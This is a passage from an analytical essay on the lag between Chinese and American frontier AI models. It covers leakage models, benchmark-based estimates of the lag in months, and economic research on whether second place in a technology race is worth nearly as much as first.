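In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's fictional account of the next few years, China's lag falls from about six months in mid-2026 to about two months after it steals an American model in 2027, according to a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. In the story, China then makes slower progress because it lacks compute. We should expect this pattern if a stolen model brings the follower up to date without making it much better at research.

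### A leader that speeds up

AI models increasingly help build their successors, so the leader may speed up over time. Suppose its speed doubles every year, while the follower's own research stays at 0.25 and the leak rate stays at 0.1. One unit is still a month of progress at the leader's original speed.

| Years since the acceleration began | Leader's speed | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
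| 0 | 1 | 7.5 units | 7.5 months |
| 1 | 2 | 11 units | 6.8 months |
| 2 | 4 | 23 units | 7.1 months |
| 3 | 8 | 48 units | 7.4 months |

The lag hardly changes and stays below the ten-month ceiling, while the capability gap grows more than sixfold. By the third year, a follower seven months behind lacks progress that would once have taken four years. Someone who tracked only the lag would think the race was stable, even though the leader's models could do far more than the follower's.

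Even this is probably too favorable to the follower. In the third year it advances by about five units a month, but its own research supplies only 0.25 of them, so it would have to absorb almost twenty times as much progress from the leader as it made itself. In the formula by Kamien and Zang discussed earlier, a follower whose research doesn't grow absorbs a shrinking share of what a growing leader produces, so the leak rate would fall. The follower would also need enough chips to turn that knowledge into working models. If either limit applied, the lag would grow as well.

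The follower's best hope in this situation would be to speed up its own research too, using copied or stolen models. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, fears that the theft of a superhuman automated researcher would erase the American lead at the worst possible time. Such a theft would do more than an ordinary one because it would raise *a* as well as close the gap. But automated researchers need chips to run and to test their ideas. AI Futures Project estimates that even a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, all as good as the best humans, would speed up AI progress only 25-fold if compute stayed the same. A follower with a fraction of the leader's chips would therefore get much less out of the same automated researcher than the leader would.

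## The measured lag between American and Chinese models

If leaks reliably keep a follower close, Chinese models should have trailed American ones by a fairly steady number of months. Since 2025, several organisations have measured the lag, and their estimates range from about six weeks to ten months.

### How to measure a lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models by score. They measure a follower's lag by taking its best model's score and finding how much earlier the leader first reached it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, matched some of its scores, so R1's lag on those tests was 4.3 months.

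This gap is backward-looking, because it compares the follower with the leader's past. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. People often care more about the forward-looking gap, but *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers can measure only the backward-looking gap today and have to forecast the other.

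If both sides advance at the same steady speed, the two gaps are equal, so a follower that is 7.5 months behind will reach the leader's current level in 7.5 months. The gaps differ when one side changes speed or the leader makes a sudden jump. Catch-up time is a separate measure that assumes the leader stops. It was 14 months for the same follower in the previous section.

The two gaps differed widely for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) estimated that K3 was 4.4–5.3 months behind. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had a limited release in April, was well ahead of K3. A Chinese model would match it about 8.6 months after that release at Moonshot's rate of progress, or 11 months after on the trend line for the best Chinese models. Anthropic's staff had been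 using a version since 24 February, and counting from that date would add six weeks to both figures.

Most benchmarks test only a few skills, so measuring a general lag means combining several. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, does this by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both from the results of many models on many tasks. Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes a weighted average of scores and chooses the weights itself.

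Even a good index gives only an approximate lag, because models are released at intervals and rarely have equal scores. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. K2.6's lag was therefore between 5 and 8.5 months. The uncertainty range for K2.6's score is 148 to 159, though some of that uncertainty probably affects all the models alike.

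### What the tests found

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose tests to suit a result. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

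CAISI found a shorter lag two months later. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the new Chinese model matched GPT-5.2 overall, which put it six months behind, and matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag always between four and 14 months. Most of its comparisons, however, are between open-weight and closed models. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven ECI points. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months, or eight points. These estimates may be low, because Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would be about seven months of progress.

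The LessWrong study used 17 benchmarks, eight of them at least partly private. For each one, it set a series of score thresholds and measured how long open models took to cross each threshold after closed models had. The gap was 4–6 months on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the private ones.

Several groups have estimated the lag in cybersecurity alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the best open models 4–7 months behind, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025. The gap was shorter on small, separate tasks than on long attacks against simulated networks. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

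The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave K3 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, but the results show that K3 had not caught up in every field.

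Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more results from the autumn. Open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind in cybersecurity.

| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 |
| End of 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 |
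| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | 8 |
| May 2026 | CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's choice of tests | 2 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 |
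| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 |

### Why the numbers disagree

Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by failing to remove the test questions from its training data. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation fairly well:

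| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford mathematics tournament | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in real software | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract visual puzzles | Partly private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
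| Cybersecurity challenges | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and far behind on the two that developers couldn't easily train for. But it also did badly on the cybersecurity challenges, which are public, so tuning can't be the whole explanation, and its abilities must also have been uneven.

American and Chinese developers both tend to report flattering scores. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 194 scores reported by laboratories with independent results for the same models. The laboratories' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese ones. DeepSeek's apparent two-month lag is therefore probably due more to its choice of tests than to inflated scores.

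The measured lag depends on which skill is tested, even within cybersecurity. Z.ai reported in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It came third among the models Z.ai tried on a test of exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's broader cybersecurity index put the model half a year behind.

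The LessWrong study gives longer gaps partly because it counts a gap for every performance threshold an open model passes. An open model that improves a lot at once may pass one threshold that a closed model crossed five months ago and another that a closed model crossed nine months ago. The study includes both gaps, although the new model's own lag is only five months. Some of the study's private benchmarks may also exaggerate the gap. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one mathematics benchmark, for instance, and outside companies that host Chinese models sometimes run them badly. The study nevertheless suggests that the gap could be larger on real work than on any benchmark, because closed laboratories get more feedback from business customers and can worry less about test scores.

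Open models were a poor proxy for Chinese ones before mid-2024, because Meta and other Western companies released some of the best open models. Restricting the LessWrong study's open models to Chinese ones barely changed its results from July 2024 onwards, but made the earlier gap notably larger. This helps explain why Epoch AI's average lag for China since 2023 is higher than its recent figures for open models.

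All these comparisons use release dates, so they leave out any models the leaders haven't released. scaling01 thought K3 looked close partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models while it was unclear whether they could legally release them.

### Narrowing until July, then signs of widening

Chinese models seemed to be catching up in the first half of 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models, including Kimi K2.6, at 54 points on its index, three to six points behind the leading closed models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57, which put it in third place, three points behind Fable 5 but level with some American models released only weeks or months earlier.

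Before K3 appeared, an unnamed Anthropic executive had put Claude 6–12 months ahead of its Chinese competitors, according to 观察者网's *中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026). After its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* argued that the supposed lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist who helped found the AI ranking site Arena, cut his estimate of the lag from 6–9 months to 2–3, according to the same 观察者网 article, which cited Bloomberg.

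K3's result depended heavily on the test. Short coding tasks and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to work through a job, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 did very well on both. In research-level mathematics, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never did so on ECI.

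Before July, the lag narrowed on some measures but not others. UK AISI's estimate of the cybersecurity lag fell, but Epoch AI's figure for open models rose slightly, and the LessWrong study found that the gap had been growing since R1's release in January 2025. The safest conclusion is that Chinese models gained ground in coding and some cybersecurity tasks, while their general lag fluctuated within a range of several months.

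Over the next three months the leaders moved ahead again. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) described more than two months in which Chinese developers released fast, cheap models but no flagships. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models in September and October, and the best open model fell 12 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. In late October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world and cut the gap to three points.

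Artificial Analysis revised its index at the end of October, and now gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that the new version includes harder reasoning, more realistic software and science tasks, and more private tests. In early December, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47.

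The new test accounts for only part of the increase from three points to 18. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) also gives K3.1 Pro 46–47 points, but puts it only 11–12 points behind the leaders. Those leaders would have scored about 58, less than any of December's top three, so EconoTimes was probably comparing it with older American models. If so, the new test accounts for about nine of the 15 extra points, and newer American models account for the other six.

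To convert the gap in points into a lag in time, we would need to know when an American model first scored 47 on the revised test. EconoTimes reports that K3.1 Pro matched an American model within 93 days on another new index, a much less alarming result for China than twelfth place.

### Four explanations for the change

Apart from the new test, the main candidates are less leakage, less compute and the leaders' use of AI in their own research. They predict different things:

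| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| A changed test | Older Chinese models also fall behind on the new test, while lags on unchanged tests stay the same |
| Less leakage | The lag widens and then levels off, and the laboratories that distilled most lose most |
| Less compute | The lag keeps widening, and Chinese flagships come out later, even when the methods are public |
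| AI-assisted research | Progress at the frontier speeds up, and developers without the best models fall behind in every country |

The revised test explains part of the fall in K3.1 Pro's ranking. 祁 thinks the revision is fair, because long and difficult tasks are a better measure of what people now want from models. If so, the old index understated a gap that already existed.

The evidence for reduced leakage is mostly based on timing. American companies tightened their defences against distillation in 2026, and 祁 argues that this deprived Chinese developers of increasingly good training data. But the quiet period began in late July, before the strongest measures in September. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved despite those measures, and that Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own architecture. Moonshot has an interest in that explanation, and it could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on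 answers collected before the crackdown. Neither side has shown what happened to a Chinese laboratory's training data.

A compute shortage fits the lack of flagships better. EconoTimes reported in late November that limits on advanced computing could push Z.ai's next major model from November into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Qi points out that Chinese developers can save compute on initial training through clever design and still run short during reinforcement learning.

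AI-assisted research is one possible reason for the wider gap. The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought that Anthropic's use of AI in research was probably the main cause. But if AI-assisted research were the main reason for the wider gap, the gap should already have been growing in the first half of 2026, when Chinese models appeared to be catching up. Unreleased models might explain the discrepancy, since Anthropic already had Mythos Preview by February. However, if AI-assisted research were the main reason, the company with the best research models should also have an advantage, and Google was only three points behind Anthropic on the December index.

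Ordinary release timing could produce some of the same pattern, because a follower appears furthest behind just after the leader's latest release and closest just after its own. Chinese flagships released in 2027 should help distinguish this effect from a lasting change, especially if CAISI or Epoch AI tests them with the same methods as before.

### What a stable lag can tell us about leakage

Excluding results on tests that developers chose themselves, most estimates of the general lag since late 2025 lie between three and eight months. That range is fairly stable, given how uncertain each measurement is, so the best Chinese models must have improved about as fast as the best American ones over several years.

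On Parrack's figures from the previous section, a leading Chinese laboratory has enough compute to do research at about 53% of an American rival's speed. If it relied on compute alone, its lag would grow by 5.6 months a year, or about 17 months in three years. The measured lag has grown by less than that, so something else made up the difference. Leakage is a plausible candidate because many channels for it are known to exist.

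But the lag doesn't show how much leakage contributed. Chinese laboratories may have used their compute better, or increased it quickly enough to keep pace. Z.ai's researchers have been building language models since before ChatGPT existed, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives their skill as the simplest explanation for how well a fairly small model performed. In the leak-rate equation, a follower whose own research moves as fast as the leader's can stay seven months behind forever without copying anything.

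When something widens or narrows the lag, leaks tend to return it to its usual size. A follower that relied only on its own research and progressed at the leader's speed would stay at the new distance. Epoch AI's data since 2023 include a gap of 14 months and later gaps of about four months, which shows that Chinese developers can catch up substantially after falling behind. This recovery would be stronger evidence of leaks if their own spending and compute had stayed the same over that period, but both grew.

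## When second place is worth having

Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. The fourth premise is that a close second is worth nearly as much as first, so we need to know how much China loses by being that far behind. We can't infer this from the low cost of copying, because a company might copy a patented drug for a tenth of what it cost to invent and still be unable to sell it.

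### The condition for following

As before, following is better when copying saves more than first place adds. If first place is worth *V* and costs *I*, second place is worth a share *s* of *V*, and *k* is the imitation cost ratio (written *r* earlier), the condition becomes

(1 − *s*)*V* < (1 − *k*)*I*

When this holds, there is a second-mover advantage, even if second place itself is worth less than first.

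If the original research costs *I* = 10, first place is worth *V* = 30, and copying costs a fraction *k* = 0.65 of the original research, Mansfield's average for manufactured products, then copying saves 3.5. A follower whose second place is worth 90% of first gives up 3 and comes out 0.5 ahead. At 80%, it gives up 6 and would have done better to lead. The two choices are equally good when *s*, the value of second place as a fraction of first, is about 0.88.

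This break-even share rises with the size of the prize. The table includes *k* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.6, the two ends of the earlier estimate for AI.

| Value of first place, as a multiple of its cost | Lowest *s* at which following wins, *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Cheap copying makes a large difference when the prize is modest relative to the cost of winning it. But when first place is worth ten times its cost, even a follower that copies at a fifth of that cost needs second place to be worth 92% as much as first to match the leader's profit.

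A follower gives up less if paying the full price wouldn't have guaranteed first place. With a one-in-five chance of winning, the break-even share in the example falls from 0.88 to 0.42. A country short of chips is probably in this position, so it could sensibly follow even if second place were worth only half as much as first.

### Someone has to go first

A country can follow only if another leads. The next table shows the outcomes for two countries, A and B, using the numbers above with *s* = 0.9. A country that leads alone gains 30 − 10 = 20, and one that follows gains 27 − 6.5 = 20.5. If both lead, each pays 10 and has an even chance of coming first. If neither leads, nobody discovers anything.

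| | B leads | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A leads | 18.5 each | A gets 20, B gets 20.5 |
| A waits | A gets 20.5, B gets 20 | 0 each |

Each country does best if the other leads. But coming second adds only 0.5 to a country's payoff, while each country loses about 20 if nobody leads. Country A should therefore lead unless it is at least 91% sure that Country B will.

Dasgupta (1988), in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*, considers both races and waiting games. Patents and scientific priority encourage rivals to race by rewarding whoever is first, while easy imitation encourages them to wait for someone else to pay for the research. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* similarly describes competition as a race when the first inventor earns a substantial premium.

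We can estimate how long a waiting game would last. Call the net value of leading *L* and the net value of following *F*, and suppose that delay reduces both by a fraction *ρ* a year. A country that waits loses *ρL* a year, but gains *F* − *L* if its rival moves in the meantime. For both countries to be willing to wait, these have to balance, which happens if each moves at an average rate of *ρL*/(*F* − *L*) a year. With two such countries, the average time before one of them moves is

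(*F* − *L*) / (2*ρL*)

If delay costs 10% a year, the countries in the table wait about six weeks. If first place is worth only 12 instead of 30, leading brings in 2, following brings in 4.3, and the average wait is nearly six years. Long waits are therefore most likely when leading is barely profitable, which doesn't describe AI laboratories that expect enormous profits.

If one firm values first place much more than the other, it will lead rather than wait. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) models two firms that can differ in this way, where the one that doesn't innovate may still benefit from the discovery. Katz and Shapiro find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. So the easier a major advance is to copy, the less likely the leader is to make one for a follower to copy. American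 laboratories have kept making major advances despite years of leakage, so either those advances are still hard enough to copy or the laboratories have other reasons to want to be first.

Other models also connect delay to the ease of copying. Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar find that when firms can copy each other's successes, patents encourage experiments and reduce delay. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel find that the cost of imitation helps determine whether firms race or wait.

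### What happened to pioneers in other markets

Business researchers have long argued about how much second place is worth. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) identified three sources of advantage for the first firm in a market: technological leadership, control of scarce assets, and the cost to customers of switching to another supplier. They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. In AI, these look fairly weak:

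| Source of advantage | How it protects the pioneer | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological leadership | Patents, secrecy or faster learning keep the product ahead | Rivals match most abilities within months |
| Scarce assets | The pioneer takes the best sites, materials or suppliers | Chips and power are scarce, but researchers can leave |
| Switching costs | Customers would have to retrain staff or replace software | Low for many programmers |
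| Network effects | More users make the product more valuable | Use produces data that may improve the next model |

Asia Society reports that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, changed nearly every month in 2025. This is some evidence that switching costs are low. The value of user data is less clear. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper on competition in AI, argues that more users give a company a lasting advantage only if their data helps its models do tasks that were previously too hard.

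Followers have advantages besides learning from the pioneer's mistakes. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, note that a pioneer often has to teach customers what the product is for and build infrastructure that later firms can use. The pioneer may also be slow to replace its own successful product.

Early studies nevertheless found that pioneers did much better. In PIMS, a widely used business database, pioneers in consumer goods had an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants. In industrial goods the shares were 29%, 21% and 15%. If a firm's gains were proportional to its market share, *s* would be about 0.59 for an early follower in consumer goods and 0.72 in industrial goods. At *k* = 0.65, following would then be better only if first place was worth less than about 0.85 times its cost in consumer goods,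 or 1.27 times its cost in industrial goods.

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) found serious flaws in earlier studies of market pioneers. The main databases left out firms that had failed. They also relied on one person at each company to say when it had entered the market, and people at successful companies may like to think of their company as a pioneer. PIMS, one of these databases, asked only whether a business was "one of the pioneers", and 52% said yes.

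To avoid these problems, Golder and Tellis went through books and magazines published when each market was new. Many famous pioneers turned out to be followers. Chux, for instance, sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers. The table compares the true pioneers in 36 product categories with the early market leaders, meaning the firms with the largest share when sales began to grow.

| | Pioneers | Early market leaders |
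|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still or again the market leader | 11% | 53% |

The comparison is weaker evidence for following than it looks, because it has a survivorship problem of its own. Golder and Tellis chose the early leaders because they had led their markets, so the right-hand column leaves out all the followers that entered early and failed. It shows that a follower can win, but not how the average follower does. The early leaders also entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in the markets that began after the Second World War, whereas a fast follower in AI aims to be only months behind.

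Lieberman and Montgomery also disagree with some of Golder and Tellis's categories. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, but Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copying. A narrower definition of the market would reclassify some successful followers as pioneers.

Whether a study finds that pioneers do better depends heavily on its methods. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, describe VanderWerf and Mahon's analysis of 90 tests from 22 studies. VanderWerf and Mahon examined four questionable practices: measuring success by market share, choosing industries that favour pioneers, ignoring differences in firms' abilities, and leaving out firms that failed. The chance of finding that pioneers did better was 99% for a study that did all four and 8% for a study that did none. But leaving out failures had no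 significant effect by itself, which is some evidence against Golder and Tellis's main complaint.

Profit is a better measure of *V* than market share, but fewer studies use it. Boulding and Christen did, and found that pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterwards. Lieberman now thinks that pioneers generally do badly and that the giants of an industry should probably be fast followers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026).

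This advice may not suit AI, because it is mainly for products that are new to the world. For new generations of an existing product, Lieberman and Montgomery recommend that established firms usually go early. Samsung, for example, was first to sell each new generation of memory chip, charged high prices until rivals arrived, and spent the profits on the next generation. Frontier models also come in generations, and a laboratory that earns the most from each one can use the money to build the next. A laboratory that comes second once might lose little, but the losses could add up over several generations.

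*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers have lower market shares and fail more often in categories where later technology is much better, and that they do worse where customers care more about quality than variety. Both conditions hold in AI. But a later entrant benefits only if it uses the better technology to make a better product. A follower that matches an old model while the leader sells a new one gets much less of this advantage.

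### Three views of the AI prize

We can't use business studies to work out what second place is worth to a country, because governments want more than sales. Writers on AI competition disagree about what the prize is. The last column of this table uses the earlier example (*I* = 10, *V* = 30, *k* = 0.65) and assumes that paying the full price guarantees first place.

| What first place brings | Likely *s* | Better choice |
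|---|---|---|
| A decisive lead that nobody can reverse | About 0 | Lead |
| A military edge that lasts as long as the lag | Anywhere from 0 to 0.9 or more | Usually lead |
| Economic gains that depend on how widely people use AI | 0.9 or more in most cases | Follow |

#### A decisive lead

Asia Society says much of Washington believes that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting and possibly permanent advantage over all others. It disputes this view and says the loudest proponents are AI laboratories and their investors, who would benefit from light regulation and government money.

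That is a reason to be suspicious of the view, but there is also an argument for it. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months can become a very large difference in capability, as in the earlier example of a leader whose speed doubles every year. The leader might then be able to stop its rival from ever catching up, in which case second place is worth nothing and no sensible discount on copying makes up for losing the prize. In the example, the leader gains 20 and the follower loses 6.5.

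Asia Society points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and expects competitors to copy AGI too. It also argues that a military lead might disappear within weeks or months unless the leader launched an all-out attack first, which would bring devastating retaliation. The nuclear comparison is only partly helpful because AGI, unlike a bomb, could help design its successor. But the argument about military leads is a serious problem for the decisive-lead view. Being far ahead for six months gives the leader a permanent advantage only if it can do something irreversible in that time and is willing to.

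A country that believes a lead in AI would be decisive might still copy its rival's research until it was close to the frontier, then spend heavily to overtake. In that case, cheap copying would help it race.

#### A military edge

Some officials and people in the industry worry mainly that China would use AGI as a weapon if it got there first. On this view a lead is valuable while it lasts, and the follower is vulnerable until it has the same capability. If an important military advance comes every *T* months and the follower is *L* months behind, then as a rough approximation

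*s* = 1 − *L*/*T*

With a lag of six months, *s* is 0.9 if such advances come every five years and 0.5 if they come every year. If they come every six months, the follower never catches up and *s* is zero. This calculation gives every month equal weight, but a government that expected a war soon would value later protection much less.

The lag between armed forces can also differ from the lag between laboratories. Asia Society says the American military can take over 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive work, and cites reports that it planned operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude. If a Chinese laboratory was seven months behind but China's armed forces could approve its model in three months, they would have it two months before American forces had the equivalent. The three-month figure is invented, but Asia Society does say Chinese agencies face much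 shorter delays.

This argument works less well for cyberattacks, because an intelligence agency could begin using a model almost immediately. Asia Society thinks these advantages are also short-lived. It notes that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on some recent cybersecurity tests. But both companies are American, so that comparison doesn't show how long China would have to wait.

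#### Gains from wide use

Asia Society itself holds the third view. It argues that models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, so the advantage goes to countries that use AI throughout their economies. It says the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 scored within a few per cent of the leading American ones and cost developers about a tenth as much.

A follower still loses something by using older models. If the gains from AI grow by 20% a year, a country that is seven months behind gets about 90% as much as the leader at any given time. If the gains double every year, it gets only 67%. Slow adoption makes the lag less important. A hospital that needs two years to reorganise its work around AI will hardly notice that its model arrived seven months late.

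How much a weaker model costs its users also depends on the task. *The Task Frontier Race* distinguishes forgiving tasks, in which people or software can catch and correct mistakes, from fragile ones, in which they can't. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *q*, and it can retry a failed step *m* times. It then completes the whole task with probability

[1 − (1 − *q*)^(*m* + 1)]^*n*

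Compare a leader that gets 99.9% of steps right with a follower that gets 99% right, on a task with 100 steps:

| | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds | Follower's success as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 90% | 37% | 0.40 |
| One retry for each step | 99.99% | 99% | 0.99 |

Mistakes often matter less in programming than in prescribing medicine, because a model that is programming can run tests and try again. A country that used AI mainly for tasks where mistakes are easy to fix could do very well with second-best models, but one that wanted AI to run critical infrastructure would have more reason to pay for the best.

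The value of *s* can also be higher for a country than for its laboratories. When rivals force a laboratory to cut its prices, it loses revenue but its customers save money. A government that cares about the whole economy can therefore welcome price cuts that the laboratory's investors have good reason to fear.

#### When nobody is sure which view is right

Even a small chance of a decisive lead can change a government's choice. Suppose it thinks second place is probably worth 95% of first, but that the winner might take everything. In the running example, following stops being worthwhile once the chance of a winner-take-all outcome exceeds about 7%. If the prize in that outcome would also be ten times as valuable, the threshold falls to about 0.7%.

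These limits rise to 56% and 5.4% for a country with only a one-in-five chance of coming first. So the United States and China could agree about the prize and still choose differently. If both saw a 5% chance of the larger decisive prize, a country with a four-in-five chance of winning should lead, and one with a one-in-five chance should follow.

### Which prize China pursues

Beijing's public programmes fit the third view best. The support for AI in factories, hospitals and schools described earlier is part of an initiative called AI Plus. According to Brookings, the latest five-year plan also names "embodied AI", which includes robots and self-driving vehicles, as a target industry. All these programmes reward using AI, which a country can do with models that are a few months old.

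Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, and Asia Society reported in 2026 that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggested that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China. These limits also suggest that Beijing does not expect a decisive race to end within a few years. If it did, it would have a strong reason to take every good chip it could get, though it might not if it expected the race to come later.

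Chinese companies' aims are harder to determine. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but Brookings considers them exceptions, and most of the companies' business choices have ordinary commercial explanations. Z.ai gets over 60% of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own systems, and MiniMax gets about 70% from selling developers abroad access to its models. According to Asia Society, Alibaba releases open models to attract cloud customers, and DeepSeek releases them to attract researchers. A laboratory that cared only about reaching AGI would also need revenue and good staff, so these choices don't rule out that ambition.

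Public programmes are also a poor guide to military aims, which a government has good reason to keep secret. Asia Society describes Chinese AI as a competitive industry in which companies mostly pursue their own interests, but adds that the state can direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. China could therefore quickly stop following if its leaders came to expect a decisive lead, even if copying remained just as cheap.

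## What expected copying does to both sides' spending

The fifth premise is that a leader spends less on research when it expects rivals to copy the results. If the follower also spends less because it can copy, then both sides race less. Economists' models support this conclusion in some cases and contradict it in others, depending largely on whether the follower wants to win or only to reach a certain level.

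### Why inventors keep only part of the value

Appropriability, the innovator's share of an innovation's value, is usually well below 100%. Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that this is because research produces information, which can be expensive to discover but costs almost nothing to reproduce. A customer who buys a discovery can reproduce it cheaply and may become a competitor. Even a firm that keeps a discovery to itself reveals part of it by using it, and employees who leave take some of it with them.

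Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, an inventor discovers that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might let the inventor charge users of that metal, but it is much harder to charge another inventor who hears the news and starts testing related metals. OpenAI was in a similar position after it announced o1, because every rival learned from the announcement that training a model to reason was worth trying.

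Arrow concluded that private firms would very likely do too little research. But he also saw an advantage in information being hard to own, since more people can then use existing discoveries.

Michael Spence developed this second point in a 1984 paper, *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*. Spillovers weaken each firm's motive to do research, but they also let several firms benefit from each unit of research. An industry with large spillovers can therefore spend much less on research than one with small spillovers and progress almost as fast.

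### A model of two firms

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, show both effects in a simple model. Two firms sell the same product at a price of

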